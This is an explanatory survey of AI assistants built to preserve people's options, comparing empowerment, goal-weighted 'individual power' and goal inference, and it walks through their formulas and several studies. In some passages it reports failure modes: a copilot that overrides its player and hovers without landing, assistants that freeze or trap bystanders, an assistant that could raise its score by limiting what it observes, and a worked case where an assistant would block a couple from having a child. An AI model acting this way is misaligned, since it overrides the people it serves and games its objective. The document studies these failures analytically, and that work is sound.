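Assistants that use language can ask people what they want as well as watch what they do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model list several things a user might mean, estimate how much an answer would improve its next action, and ask only if the improvement was enough to justify the question. They tested it on household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained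 specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about half of the preferences. The users were simulated, so the results may differ with real people.

In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct its answer afterwards. This is sensible, because a correctable answer leaves the user's options open and the assistant can learn from the correction what they meant. Models using ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't adapt. They asked very few questions when they reasoned at length, apparently because they used the reasoning to improve the answer instead of checking whether they had understood the request.

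Humans also find the task hard. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people took the assistant's role and questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products. They put the right one first 48% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing, so the questions helped a lot but still left many errors. Some of these may be due to the simulation. Even so, it would be rash to trust a probability of 0.9 about what someone wants to do with the next few years of their life based on one phone call to a decorator.

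### Between counting and guessing

Weighting goals by probability doesn't require the assistant to infer anything from the person's behaviour. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent its own task and a ready-made probability distribution over what others may value. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward for the situation it leaves behind. If $r_1$ is the reward from its own task and $s'$ is the final state, its reward for the last step is

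$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a possible *value function*, which gives the reward someone could expect to collect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The designer sets the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The agent ignores everyone else if $\alpha_2$ is 0 and ignores its own task if $\alpha_1$ is 0. In a small simulated workshop, an agent that has finished with a tool may carry it around for the rest of its shift. A version of the reward that covers people working at the same time gives the agent a reason to return the tool.

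Unlike AUP, *Be Considerate* gives an agent a clear reason not to lock someone in a room, because that person could then expect to achieve very little. But the designer has to decide how to combine the person's possible value functions. With equal probabilities on the four goals, the formula above gives menu A 0.25 and menu B 0.75, as in the assistance game. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a cautious version that considers only the lowest-scoring value function. It can't rank the menus, because each leaves at least one goal unachievable. Another version gives no credit for making people better off than they were at the start. If the person could open neither menu without help, this version scores both at zero.

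Heitzig and Potham doubt that an assistant can reliably learn what a particular person wants, because goals change and the same behaviour can fit many of them. They nevertheless suggest a middle ground, in which the assistant starts out neutral and gradually learns weights for the goals. Individual power would become

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}w_g\,C(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $w_g$ is the current probability of goal $g$ and the rest is as before. Equal weights rank situations exactly as the plain count does. Designers could then adjust how quickly the assistant learns and how quickly it forgets.

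Forgetting is a simple way for the assistant to allow for changes of mind. Suppose its belief that the person wants to repaint is 0.9, and this belief moves halfway back towards 0.25 each month without new evidence. After one month the belief is 0.575 and the assistant still prefers menu A. After two months it is 0.41 and the assistant prefers menu B again. The assistant doesn't need a theory of why people reconsider, but someone has to choose the rate of forgetting, and a person who still wants the paint in the third month will have to say so again.

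Even with learned weights, this assistant would not always act like one in an assistance game. Suppose the person is equally likely to have either of two goals, and the assistant can either give them a 60% chance of achieving whichever one they have or make just one of the goals certain. An assistance-game assistant chooses the 60% chance, because making one goal certain would help the person only half the time. With $\zeta$ at 2, the weighted measure is 0.36 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the assistant makes one goal certain. The two approaches agree once the assistant is sure of the person's goal, but by then the measure gives no weight to other options.

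Heitzig and Potham also suggest keeping the two ideas separate. An assistant could pursue the person's inferred goals subject to a rule that people's power must not decline over the long run. The rule would protect options even when the assistant is confident about the person's goals, but they warn that it might be impossible to satisfy.

The assistant could also show the person its guess. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that inference alone can't establish what someone wants, because their priorities and constraints may not be visible to the system. Asking people to list their goals isn't enough either, since they often leave out aims they later recognise as important. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want AI systems to propose goals and people to revise and endorse them before the system acts. In the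 two-menu example, the assistant would tell the person that it thinks they want to repaint and that this would rule out the job, the course and the time with their parent. This requires a question that was wasteful by the calculation, but it gives the one person in ten who doesn't want paint a chance to object.

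## Does counting states already favour some goals?

An assistant that weights goals has to get the weights from a source such as the person's behaviour or the designer's opinion. Empowerment's formula contains neither goals nor weights, but the way the assistant's model divides up the world can have the same effect as weights, because dividing one outcome into more states is equivalent to giving it more weight.

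### Splitting an outcome

In the two-menu example, menu B offers a job abroad, caring for a parent, or study, and scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Suppose the college has eight identical lockers, each new student picks one, and the assistant's model starts recording the choice. Studying now counts as eight states instead of one, so menu B has ten outcomes and scores $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. This is more than the 3 bits for the eight paint colours on menu A. The assistant switches to menu B, even though nobody cares which locker a student gets.

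If the person can choose freely among $m_i$ versions of each outcome $i$, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}=\log_2\sum_i m_i.$$

When the person is certain to attain any goal they pursue, weighted individual power has the same formula, with the weights $w_g$ in place of the numbers $m_i$. A designer who gave studying a weight of 8 and the other two paths a weight of 1 each would also get 3.32 bits, but people would expect the designer to justify the 8.

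The extra weight is most harmful when options compete. Suppose money runs short and the assistant can keep open either studying or both of the other paths. Without the lockers, studying alone is worth 0 bits and the other two are worth 1 bit, so the assistant keeps the job and parent paths open. With the lockers, studying alone is worth 3 bits, so the assistant gives up the other two. Relative reachability, a special case of AUP, has the same weakness because it averages over states.

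Effective empowerment, which counts only the influence people actually use, reduces the problem. In the earlier example, a quarter of people chose to study and menu B scored 1.5 bits. If the students spread evenly over the lockers, the split adds 3 bits for the quarter who study, or 0.75 bits overall. That is less than the 1.74 bits it adds to standard empowerment, but still a large increase for a choice of locker.

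### What the link to reward assumes

None of this would matter much if raising a person's empowerment reliably got them more of what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove a result of this kind for effective empowerment:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\leq\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

Here $J$ is the person's average reward over all the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. As before, $\beta$ describes how reliably they choose, and $e$ is about 2.718. The result holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts nearly as much as the present.

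Rearranging the formula shows that the average reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With $\beta$ at 5, an empowerment of 1 (in units of about 1.44 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54, and an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees at least 0.27. A high average reward does not guarantee high empowerment. An assistant could cut empowerment from 1 to 0.25 while raising the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, and the theorem would hold both before and after. The guaranteed minimum is also lower for people who choose more reliably. With $\beta$ at 50, an empowerment of 1 guarantees an average reward of only 0.05.

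The proof has two steps. First, over a long enough horizon, a person's current actions carry information about the distant future only by revealing their reward function, so they can't carry more information about the future than about the reward function. Second, actions reveal a lot about the reward function only if choosing well makes a real difference to the reward. Together, these steps give the bound.

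This argument holds only if the person understands how the assistant will respond. So it doesn't cover the paint order form with shuffled labels, where the person's choice determines the colour but they never get the one they want.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states. Suppose a fixed amount of reward is divided among the states at random, with every division equally likely. When menu B has three outcomes, studying gets a third of the reward on average and has a 25% chance of getting more than half. When the model records the lockers, studying gets 80% on average and has a 98% chance of getting more than half. Describing one outcome in more detail has changed the assumed population from one with varied goals to one that mostly favours studying.

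A uniform spread also leaves out many ordinary goals. Someone who wants the flat repainted but doesn't mind which colour gives eight states exactly the same reward, and the chance of drawing such a reward function at random is zero. Because the budget is fixed, a high reward for green makes a high reward for teal slightly less likely, although people who like one often like the other. The assumption also doesn't allow for things that nearly everyone wants, such as being well rather than ill.

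Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions of rewards if it includes "a correction term" favouring the states people are more likely to want. Adding this term would mean weighting the goals.

The other assumption is that some pair of policies for the person and the assistant gives every state a chance of being reached from the start. The two-menu example satisfies this, because an assistant acting at random might open either menu. But the proof also assumes that once both policies are fixed, the distant future doesn't depend on the current state or action, which is false if opening one menu closes the other for good. The theorem is therefore most convincing when people can undo their choices, which is also when preserving options is least urgent.

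### Three axioms that lead to counting

There is another way to defend counting, which starts from freedom and doesn't mention reward. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations:* any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. *Strict monotonicity:* a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
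3. *Independence:* adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that these axioms together force a ranking by the number of options, though each sounds harmless on its own. The first axiom ranks a menu with only green paint equal to a menu with only the job abroad, and independence keeps them equal when the same further options are added to both. So swapping one option for another never changes a menu's rank. The second and third axioms imply that adding an option always raises the rank, so only the number of options determines the ranking.

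Menu A therefore offers more freedom than menu B, because it has eight options and menu B has three. Empowerment ranks menus the same way when every outcome is certain, so anyone who accepts the axioms has a reason to accept empowerment's ranking here.

The paint colours make independence hard to accept. If teal is added to both green alone and the job alone, independence requires "green or teal" to offer exactly as much freedom as "the job or teal". But teal adds very little for someone who already has green, and rather more for someone whose only option was a job abroad. Strict monotonicity is easier to defend, since the choice between green and teal could count as a tiny gain in freedom, but independence makes this gain count as a full extra option.

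Counting goals instead of states doesn't avoid the difficulty. Heitzig and Potham use similar axioms, including neutrality and their own independence axiom, and their measure also reduces to a count when every attainable goal is certain. Both approaches also assume a given list of things to count. Amartya Sen raises a separate objection, that a count ignores how good the options are.

### Allowing for similarity

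Economists have tried to improve on counting by taking similarity into account. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compares counting with a criterion based on the range that a menu covers. This deals with near-duplicates but can also give no weight to clearly different options. If the eight colours ran from white to black, a menu with only white and black would cover the same range as all eight.

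Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give the example of a new left-wing party. It adds a lot to voters' choice if the existing parties are four right-wing parties and a centrist one, but little if the four are left-wing instead. One measure they discuss is the smallest number of groups into which the options can be sorted so that all the options in each group are similar to one another.

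If all eight colours are similar, menu A has one group and menu B has three, so menu B wins. But suppose the colours run from light to dark and each is similar only to its immediate neighbours. Then no group can have more than two colours, so menu A has four groups and wins. If colours two steps apart also count as similar, three groups are enough and the menus tie.

The result depends on which options count as similar. Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity is "a matter of objective judgment or social norms" rather than individual opinion. That is reasonable when the options are political parties. But if an assistant used this standard, a painter who cares a great deal about the difference between green and teal would have to accept other people's view that they are much the same.

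Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for degrees of similarity by adding up the attributes that the options have. In a handbook chapter called *Diversity*, they use whales, rhinoceroses and sharks as an example. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so a collection containing both counts "mammal" only once. The value of a collection $S$ is

$$v(S)=\sum_{A\,\cap\, S\,\neq\,\varnothing}\lambda_A,$$

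where each attribute $A$ is represented by the set of things that have it, and $\lambda_A$ is its weight. The sum includes every attribute that at least one thing in $S$ has.

For the menus, suppose that "repainted flat", "job abroad", "caring for a parent" and "studying" each have a weight of 10, and that each colour has a weight of 1. Menu A, with its eight colours, is then worth 10 + 8 = 18, and menu B is worth 30. Recording the lockers adds only the weight the designer gives them, which can be zero. But if each colour had a weight of 3, menu A would be worth 34, more than menu B.

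This amounts to counting goals. An attribute is a set of options, just as a goal is a set of states, and an attribute counts when the menu contains an option that has it. If every option is certain once chosen, weighted individual power is $\log_2 v(S)$. Heitzig and Potham could therefore allow for similarity by listing broad goals, such as "study something", alongside narrow ones, such as studying each subject. A fourth subject would then add less than the first.

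Nehring and Puppe also show that the values of all possible collections uniquely determine the attribute weights. A plain count gives a weight of 1 to the attribute unique to each option and zero to any attribute that two options share. So an assistant that counts states favours goals that only one state would satisfy, and gives no weight to goals that several states would satisfy, such as "repaint the flat in some colour".

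Eleven outcomes have 2,047 possible attributes, so a designer has to choose among them. Nehring and Puppe cite another economist's argument that measuring diversity always involves some value judgment.

### The same problem with lists of goals

Supporters of empowerment can make the same complaint about goal counts, which change when a designer splits one goal into several. Heitzig and Potham warn that such distortions can be deliberate as well as accidental. For example, a paint company that helped write the list of goals would have a reason to include every shade it sells as a separate goal.

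Their alternative does away with the separate list by making every state a goal. If the world model branches like a tree, so that no two routes lead to the same state, individual power can then be calculated one step at a time:

$$2^{I(s)}=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,\text{ aiming for }s')^{\zeta}\;2^{I(s')}.$$

The 1 is for the current state, which the person has already attained. Each next state $s'$ adds its own total, reduced for delay and for the chance of failing to get there. This also saves computation, because the assistant no longer has to work through a list of goals.

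The lockers now matter again, as the scores in bits show (ignoring delay):

| Measure | Menu A | Menu B | Menu B with lockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 | 1.58 | 3.32 |
| Individual power, original four goals | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Individual power, every state a goal | 3.17 | 2 | 3.46 |

The score also depends on how finely the model divides time. If the model treats the delivery of the paint as a separate state, each colour counts twice, once on delivery and once on the wall. Menu A's score then rises to $\log_2 17$, or 4.09 bits, and exceeds the lockers' score, although the person has no new choices.

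If different routes can lead to the same state, the formula still works, but it counts each route as a separate goal. A green wall would count twice if the paint could be ordered by phone or online and the model recorded the two orders as different intermediate states. Empowerment counts the green wall once, provided the final state doesn't record how the paint was ordered. The version designed to remove an arbitrary list therefore depends more than empowerment does on how the model records intermediate states.

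Weighting goals by probability avoids the splitting problem, but then the assistant needs evidence about what people want, which both kinds of count were meant to make unnecessary.

### Weights that nobody chooses

The best defence of empowerment is that its weights come from facts about the person. If the college assigned lockers at random, menu B would stay at 1.58 bits however much detail the model recorded about them, because the person's choice would not affect which locker they got. Once a model includes everything the person can influence, further detail does not raise the score. A list of goals has no such limit, since a designer can always add another variant.

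The original definition of empowerment has a second limit, because it counts only what the agent can perceive. If a colour-blind person sees four of the eight colours as identical, menu A gives them five distinguishable results, or 2.32 bits. This reduction follows from their eyesight, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much colour matters to them.

This is a good answer to the objection that the designer is covertly favouring some goals. In practice, though, designers use simplified models, and by choosing what to leave out they regain much of their discretion to do so.

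Even with a perfect model, a more basic problem would remain, because a weighting can be bad even if nobody chose it. If students pick their own lockers, the eight lockers count in full, because the person can choose one and tell it from the others. A sheet of paper with 20 squares, each of which the person can shade or leave blank, allows about a million different drawings, or 20 bits. By this measure, an assistant should protect the paper before all three life paths. A longer horizon would include the further possibilities that each path leads to, but it would also include more sheets of paper.

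Counting only what people can perceive has the opposite fault, because it leaves out differences they care about. A donor to a distant charity may care a great deal about how the money is used but never see the result. If only the donor's perceptions count, an assistant has no reason to protect their choice between two charities that send identical receipts.

### Where the two families differ

When a person makes a single choice and is certain to get what they pick, counting states is a special case of counting goals, where exactly one state satisfies each goal. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is then about how to weight goals. A designer who prefers counting states because it is neutral has in effect chosen a list of goals with one entry per state.

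However, adjusting the model can't turn every goal count into a state count. With the weights used earlier, one colour is worth 11 and all eight are worth 18, because they share the goal of repainting. A state count that gave each colour 11 would give all eight 88. Merging the colours into one state would remove the exaggeration, but then having a choice of colour would be worth nothing. Counting goals lets a designer give that choice some value without exaggerating it.

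The larger difference appears when people make mistakes, as on the order form with shuffled labels. Empowerment can't reflect that problem however the colours are weighted, because the calculation doesn't include what the person is trying to do. Individual power does reflect it, so here one family measures control over what happens and the other measures success in bringing about what one intends.

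A list of goals is also much easier to inspect than a state count. A person can read in the list that studying counts eight times as much as caring for a parent, and object. To find the same weighting in a state count, they would have to know that the assistant's model keeps track of lockers.

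## What assistants do when trained to preserve options

Most of the evidence about how these assistants behave comes from training them on some version of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's results on menus and confirmation are calculations, and their one training experiment didn't test a rival method. The experiments mostly compare counting states with guessing what the person wants, so they can't settle whether counting goals works better than counting states.

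### Clearing a path for a simulated person

In the block-moving simulation by Du and colleagues, the assistant that inferred the person's target from a list often failed when the list was wrong. They compared it with an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment. To estimate empowerment, this assistant simulated 1,000 random futures and counted the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. Each method had 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the target within 1,000 steps. These are the results when four blocks walled the person in at the centre of the grid:

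| Assistant | Success | Average steps, successful trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from a correct list of two | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from a list of two that omits it | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from a list of every square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Listing every square as a possible target guaranteed that the list included the real one, but the assistant still failed half the time because it was often unsure which square was the target and put a block on it. A wide prior may therefore not be enough to keep an assistant safe. The failures were partly due to the inference method, though. A person who waits beside a block probably wants to be where the block is, and a better model of behaviour would take that into account.

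Empowerment never failed here, but it took almost twice as many steps as goal inference from a correct short list. Its advantage also depended on the layout. When two blocks trapped the person in a corner, goal inference succeeded in at least 90% of trials even with a bad list.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the grid harder by using up to ten blocks. They also replaced the random futures with neural networks that learn to recognise which later states follow from the present one. One network uses the person's current action and another doesn't. If knowing the action makes the later state much easier to recognise, the action has a lot of influence, and the assistant receives a higher reward.

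With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the earlier one by Du and colleagues but eventually did about as well. On the more crowded grids, the new method did much better, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

Myers and colleagues then tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The "person" was a program trained by imitation. The scores are the average rewards in three kitchens:

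| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its win over reward inference is weaker evidence of how it would compare with good inference, because reward inference did no better than random in two of the kitchens and only slightly better in the third. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built a year later inferred goals well enough to be useful to real players.

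In one episode, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would presumably have produced a dish sooner, but the assistant was rewarded for making the person's actions matter, so it added to the pot the person had started.

All the people in these tests were simulated, and the assistant could see every action they took. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a person's actions may be hard to observe in practice. They also warn that an assistant that can limit what it observes might raise its score without helping.

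### Sharing the controls with real people

Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site using three thrusters. Most attempts end in a crash. A copilot program shared the controls and could override the player's inputs. It had a record of the player's last 20 actions but not the location of the landing site.

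Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. From each position, the program simulated ten random flights and measured how widely their end points were spread. It added this spread, multiplied by a small weight, to the copilot's ordinary reward:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

Here $c$ is the weight, set to 0.001 in the study, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the estimated empowerment. The ordinary reward depended on landing at the site, so the copilot received some information about the goal during training, and empowerment supplemented it.

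Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained on the ordinary reward alone, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between players so that practice wouldn't favour either copilot. On average, players succeeded in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot ($p<0.0001$).

The evidence on whether people felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other. Taken alone, that difference has a $p$-value of 0.025. But the survey compared the copilots on seven statements, which made a chance difference on at least one of them more likely, and correcting for this raises the $p$-value to 0.175. The only difference that remained significant after correction was that people agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made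 parts of the task easier.

Players commented that the empowerment copilot made the lander slower and steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters, which may explain the mixed ratings. The substitute measure could easily reward this trade-off, because it records how far the lander might travel and not who is steering. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the person's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled when both control the same craft. The study is good evidence that the method helps people land, but much weaker evidence that it preserves their autonomy.

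Ellis and colleagues instead trained a programming assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and then stop. Predictable actions carry little information about the future, so programmers have almost no empowerment while typing predictable code. The assistant might as well type it and leave the less predictable choices to the programmer.

To train the assistant, they took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch that met the condition

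$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{program so far})<\eta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for the whole stretch, a token is a word or part of a word, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the stretch must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the model gives the next three pieces of a program probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first two together have a probability of 0.86, and adding the third lowers it to 0.51. The assistant would learn to write two pieces and let the programmer decide on the third. Nobody had to rate any suggestions for this.

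Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with language models playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one model, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative way of training or limiting the same assistant. With a larger model as the programmer, the pair solved 28.2%, compared with 17.0%. However, the simulated programmer couldn't change code it had already written, so any wrong assumption it accepted was permanent. This favours a cautious assistant more than real programming does.

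In a subsequent study, 18 people used two assistants on the same problem, for 15 minutes each. The comparison assistant was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using it | 78% of people | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
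| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. People also judged the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant in 61% of cases, but that could easily be chance. The study shows that programmers liked this assistant better. It is harder to say why, because the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked any assistant that suggested less. The threshold in this study was also looser, with $\eta$ at 4, which allows a stretch of text whose total probability is as low as 6%, so suggestions could go well beyond the obvious.

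Predictability is also an imperfect guide to which choices matter. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference. The way a program stores passwords may matter a great deal, even if the standard method is easy to predict. A programmer who wants to depart from that method will get a confident suggestion to follow it, but they can reject it, so the mistake does little harm in a text editor. An assistant that acted on its predictions, such as by enrolling someone in the course that people like them usually take, would need a much better reason to think the choice was trivial.

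### What happens to everyone else

These studies measure how well an assistant helps one person, but other people often share the same space. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan their work. This effect is unintended, but the assistant has no reason to avoid it because its objective includes only the manager.

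To measure this, Yang and colleagues define *bystander disempowerment* as the empowerment a bystander would have with a reference assistant minus what they have with the trained one:

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference})-J_B(\text{trained}).$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments discounted. The reference assistant acts at random.

They use empowerment because it falls when someone loses influence, even if every state stays reachable. Suppose a bystander has two buttons that book different meeting rooms, giving them 1 bit of empowerment. If the manager's assistant starts picking the room at random, whichever button the bystander presses, both rooms remain possible but the bystander's empowerment falls to zero. Relative reachability would show no loss, because the assistant can still book either room.

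Yang and colleagues tested assistants in 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walked towards their own targets, and boxes got in their way. The assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and support the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts for each level of ability:

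| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Increasing the user's empowerment often harmed the bystander, but inferring the user's goal did more harm when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues suspect that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes that the bystander will move at random when it estimates the user's options, so it gains less from freezing the bystander. The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows were not statistically significant.

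The damage took several forms. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stood on that target for the rest of the trial. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner.

In the last case, the assistant did nothing to the trapped bystander. It counts as disempowering them only because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. A bystander can therefore be "disempowered" without being worse off than with no assistant at all. The estimate is also rough, because it covers only three steps and simulates everyone, including the assistant, moving at random. It will detect a box left across a doorway, but it could miss an assistant that reacts to the bystander's every move, as in the meeting-room example.

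An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues did this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached targets more often, but the user reached them less often. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whose interests should come first.

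### Achieving a goal uses up options

In the Lunar Lander study, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player it was meant to help and hovered without landing. They describe this as prioritizing stability too much. Hovering also keeps every landing site available, whereas landing at one site ends the flight and rules out the others.

The weight on the empowerment bonus can determine whether the copilot lands. Suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, while each second in the air earns a bonus of 1 point for empowerment. A copilot that can hover for more than 100 seconds does better by not landing. If the designer cuts the bonus to 0.01 points, the copilot would have to hover for almost three hours to earn as much as it would by landing, so it lands. The designer can tune the weight in this game because they know that people want to land,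 but tuning is much harder for an assistant that is supposed to help without knowing what people want. An AUP agent with too large a penalty also did not finish its task, because finishing removed its ability to do anything else.

This problem is easy to miss in the gridworlds, because walking onto one square leaves the others within reach. It is obvious in the two-menu example, where the person can choose any of eight colours before ordering paint and so has 3 bits of empowerment. Once the flat is painted green, they no longer have that choice. An assistant that aimed only to preserve the 3 bits would have a reason to stop the person from ordering.

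*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state, so an agent maximises it by reaching good starting points. The paper's agents, which maximised their own empowerment and not a person's, learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter. A house is a good starting point for many activities. But people also have goals they want to achieve, and the state that achieves a goal may be a poor starting point.

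The same conflict arises in an example from Myers and colleagues, in which a couple is deciding whether to have a child. If they can visit ten holiday destinations now but only three with a child, their empowerment over holidays would fall from 3.32 bits to 1.58. The score counts only the lost destinations, even though the couple would have chosen to have the child and might never regret it.

### Giving credit for goals already achieved

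Individual power is better in this respect, because Heitzig and Potham give full credit for a goal that the person has already achieved. If there were only one landing site, and landing there were the only goal, a copilot that maximised individual power would land. The capability would be below 1 while the lander was in the air, because of the delay, and would rise to 1 when it touched down. Empowerment would be zero both in the air and on the ground, since only one outcome is possible.

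When goals compete, the credit may not be enough. Suppose the couple's goals are the ten destinations, each available immediately, and having a child, which would take a year with a discount factor of 0.9. If $\zeta=2$, the sum inside the logarithm is $10+0.9^2=10.81$ before they have the child and $3+1=4$ afterwards.

| Measure | Before the child | After the child | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over holidays | 3.32 bits | 1.58 bits | −1.74 |
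| Individual power, ten separate destinations | 3.43 bits | 2 bits | −1.43 |
| Individual power, one goal of "travel somewhere" | 0.86 bits | 1 bit | +0.14 |

The credit reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Being able to have a child soon already added 0.81 to the couple's sum, so having one adds only 0.19, and they lose seven destinations, each worth 1. Under the neutrality axiom, a child counts for no more than a trip to Lisbon. Merging the destinations into a single goal reverses the result, but then the result is determined by how the designer lists the goals.

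An assistant that also cares about the couple's future power might prefer to take away their option of having a child. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to withhold the means of self-harm unless the person will most probably not use them, because the harm would reduce the person's power later. The formula does not distinguish an injury from any other event that reduces what a person can do, and in this example having a child is such an event.

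Suppose the assistant could stop the couple from ever having a child, and that it weighs this year and next year equally. The simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's rule has the assistant try to keep the total of $2^{-I}$ low, where $I$ is individual power. If it blocks the option, the total over the two years is $1/10+1/10=0.2$. If it leaves the couple alone, this year contributes $1/10.81$, or about 0.093. Next year contributes the same if they have no child and $1/4$ if they do. Blocking therefore gives the lower total whenever the chance that they will have the child is above about 9.5%. Counting the child as another person strengthens the case for blocking, because every extra person adds to the total. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into problems of population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people.

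Their assistant doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, which would make this behaviour less frequent without removing the reason for it. Weighting the goals would remove the reason in some cases. The goal of having a child would need about 37 times the weight of each destination for the couple's current score to rise when they have the child. If the weights are probabilities, the assistant would have to be about 79% sure that the couple want a child more than any of the holidays. A couple who are still deciding will not give it that much evidence, so the designer would have to add the extra weight, on the grounds that having a child matters more than a choice of holidays.

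## Does choosing plausible goals bring welfare judgments back?

A designer who gives having a child 37 times the weight of a holiday has to defend the number. The obvious defence is that having a child is the more plausible goal, but "plausible" has at least three meanings. A goal can be:

- *probable*, if this person probably has it
- *held*, if some people have it
- *reasonable*, if it makes sense for someone to have it

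It is a question of fact whether a goal is probable or whether the person holds it, but to call the goal reasonable, a designer has to judge what is worth wanting. A designer who does this by asking what would be good for the person is making a welfare judgment.

Studying passes all three tests, so a designer can slide from one meaning to another without noticing. Other goals pass only one.

### Gambling away the savings

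Suppose menu B, which already offers a job abroad, caring for a parent and studying, also lets the person gamble away their savings. Some people hold the goal of risking everything they have, but it is improbable for most people, and many would deny that it is reasonable.

If the designer lists gambling as a goal, menu B makes four goals attainable and scores $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits of individual power. If the designer leaves it out, the menu scores 1.58 bits whether or not the person can gamble. The assistant can then remove the option to gamble without lowering the score, and any gain elsewhere, however small, gives it a reason to do so.

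Giving an option a low weight is safer than leaving it out. If gambling has a weight of 0.1 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the menu scores $\log_2 3.1$, or 1.63 bits, and closing the gambling option lowers the score by about 0.05 bits. This protection is weak, but the assistant still needs a gain that offsets this loss to justify closing the option.

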